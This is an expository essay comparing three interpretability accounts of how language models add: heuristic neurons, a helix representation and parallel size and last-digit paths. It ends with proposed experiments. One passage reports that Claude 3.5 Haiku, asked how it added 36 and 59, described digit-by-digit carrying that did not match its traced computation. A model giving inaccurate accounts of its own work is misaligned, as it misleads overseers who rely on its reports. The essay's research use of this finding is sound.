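In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) explain a language model's arithmetic in terms of single neurons. They studied mainly Llama3-8B, using numbers from 0 to 300. For addition, a circuit with six attention heads and all the layers of neurons had a faithfulness of 0.97. In each of the later layers, only about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, mattered much. They classified 91 per cent of these as implementing heuristics, or rules of thumb. For instance, one neuron is active in subtractions when the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

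Several neurons can pick out the right answer together, so no single neuron has to. Suppose that for 36 + 59 one neuron adds a point to every answer from 80 to 99, another to every answer from 90 to 119, and a third to every answer that ends in 5. The answer 95 gets three points, while 85, 94 and 105 get two each.

To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons that followed one type of rule. On problems the rule applied to, average accuracy across the four arithmetic operations fell by 29 percentage points from 95 per cent. It fell by less on other problems. Removing neurons for several of a problem's rules at once reduced accuracy much more. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced it almost to zero. A weakness of the account is that the researchers chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons, which they acknowledge may have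 imposed human categories on the model.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe how models represent the numbers instead. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that a model represents each number by its position along a line and around four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and one circle together make a helix, like a spring, so they call the whole arrangement a generalised helix. The models then add numbers by rotation, as in the clock algorithm. Here are the positions for 36 + 59, in fractions of a turn:

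| Number | Circle of 2 | Circle of 5 | Circle of 10 | Circle of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 59 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Total, without whole turns | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The totals are the positions for 95. They are also the positions for 195, but the line separates the two.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix mainly in GPT-J, by patching the right first number into a sum that had the wrong one. At the most effective layer, this raised the right answer's score by 8.34 points. Patching in a reconstruction from the helix, which describes each number with only nine values, raised the score by 7.21 points, or 86 per cent as much. A curve with nine values but no circles raised it by only 3.09 points. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no useful effect, so the method doesn't work for just any arrangement.

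The helix works less well on some other tasks. When the model had to multiply by 1.5, patching in the helix produced 66 per cent of the full effect, compared with 85 per cent for a general-purpose summary of the same size. The model probably represents something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

The third account is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used features from a kind of transcoder in place of neurons and followed how the features influenced one another. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and another that determines from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5. The estimate only has to fall between 90 and 100, because 95 is then the nearest number that ends in 5.

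When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. A model's own account of its method is therefore not reliable evidence about any of these levels.

Ranking the accounts by the shares they explain would be a mistake, because the figures measure different things. The 0.97 is the faithfulness of a circuit, while the 86 per cent is how much information about one number the helix preserves. Both figures come only from problems that the models got right, so neither shows how well an account explains mistakes. Tracing the paths for 36 + 59 shows how one answer arises, rather than giving an average over many sums.

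### Whether the accounts conflict

The three accounts could describe one process. Suppose a neuron reads the position of the sum on the circle of 10, and its activation is

g(cos(angle from 5) − 0.9)

where *g* sets negative values to zero. If the sum ends in 5, the cosine is 1 and the neuron is active. If it ends in 4 or 6, the cosine is 0.81 and the neuron is silent. Nikankin and colleagues would classify this neuron as a rule about the last digit.

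Suppose a second neuron reads the circle of 100 in the same way, with 95 as its centre. It is active for sums from 88 to 102, so it seems to follow a rule about a range. The only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95. Together, the two neurons do what the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku do, although both only read positions on a helix.

Studies of real models provide some evidence for this. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs to individual neurons in GPT-J in terms of the helix. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in the first layer of Llama3-8B that respond to properties such as ending in 8 or being greater than 100, and they think later rules build on these properties. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so their accounts don't differ simply because they studied different models.

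Researchers still disagree about how general the models' method of addition is. Nikankin and colleagues argue that the models use a collection of rules, some of which don't respond when they should, rather than a robust algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models use one algorithm for all the sums in their study.

We could test this by changing only part of a number. In 36 + 59, for example, we could keep the line and the circle of 100 for 36 but replace its three smaller circles with those of 72. If the model handles size and last digit separately, its answer should still be about 95 but end in 1, because 2 + 9 = 11. The answer should therefore be 91, which is wrong for both 36 + 59 and 72 + 59.

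Either account could explain the result for one sum, so we would need to repeat the experiment for thousands of pairs of numbers. If the model uses one general method, the swap should work about equally well for all of them. If it uses a patchwork, the swap should fail for particular pairs, and the failures should match the gaps in the responses of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues identified.

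*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same neurons handle a sum in symbols, in words and in computer code. Shared neurons would count against the most fragmented version of the patchwork. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) proposes that different operations share one numerical frame. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) claims that Llama uses base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts such as months. To find the month six months after August, for example, a model might calculate 8 + 6 = 14 and convert 14 to February, although a circle of 12 would give the answer directly.

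### Choosing a description of addition

The first four rows of this table concern networks that add modulo a fixed number, and the last three concern language models.

| Level | Number of units | What it predicts | Intervention it supports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | About 227,000 | Every output | Copying or compressing the network | Why the answers are right |
| Neurons | 433 of 512 | Which inputs activate each neuron | Replacing a neuron with a formula | How the neurons produce a sum together |
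| Frequencies | 5 | The scores of wrong answers | Removing a frequency | Which neurons carry it |
| Approximate groups | One general procedure | How many frequencies a larger modulus needs | Changing the modulus or the design | Whether the network rotates or averages |
| Heuristic neurons | About 3,200 in Llama3-8B | Which problems suffer if we remove a rule | Adjusting the neurons behind one answer | How the neurons' inputs come about |
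| Helix | 9 values per number | The effect of swapping one number for another | Moving a number around one circle | Part of what other operations use |
| Size and last digit | 2 paths | What kind of mistake to expect | Disrupting one path | How many sums work this way |

The last row is the best place to start when predicting a language model's errors. If the estimate of size is wrong, the answer should have the right last digit but be off by 10 or more. If the last digit is wrong, the answer should be off by only a few. This predicts the kind of error, but not which sums will go wrong. The heuristic neurons help little with that. In Llama3-8B, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, and the neurons' combined support for the right answer was only slightly lower.

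The row for heuristic neurons is the most useful for fixing one error. An engineer can find the neurons that are active on the sum the model gets wrong and check which of them give the right answer too little support. But a neuron that favours every answer from 90 to 119 affects thousands of other sums, so the engineer would have to test those too.

The helix is the best place to start when asking whether the method carries over to longer numbers, because that question is about the procedure. The evidence so far isn't encouraging. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, with numbers up to 99, but only 23 per cent in Nikankin and colleagues' test, with numbers up to 300. Its representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100.

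Llama 3 models split numbers above 999 into several tokens, which raises a further problem. The helix describes how a model adds two single-token numbers, but not how it carries from one token to the next. To test whether a model can carry between tokens, we could compare 123,456 + 321,123, which needs no carry between the two groups of three digits, with 123,456 + 321,789, which does. If the model gets only the first kind right, its method works within each token but doesn't extend to longer numbers that need a carry between tokens.
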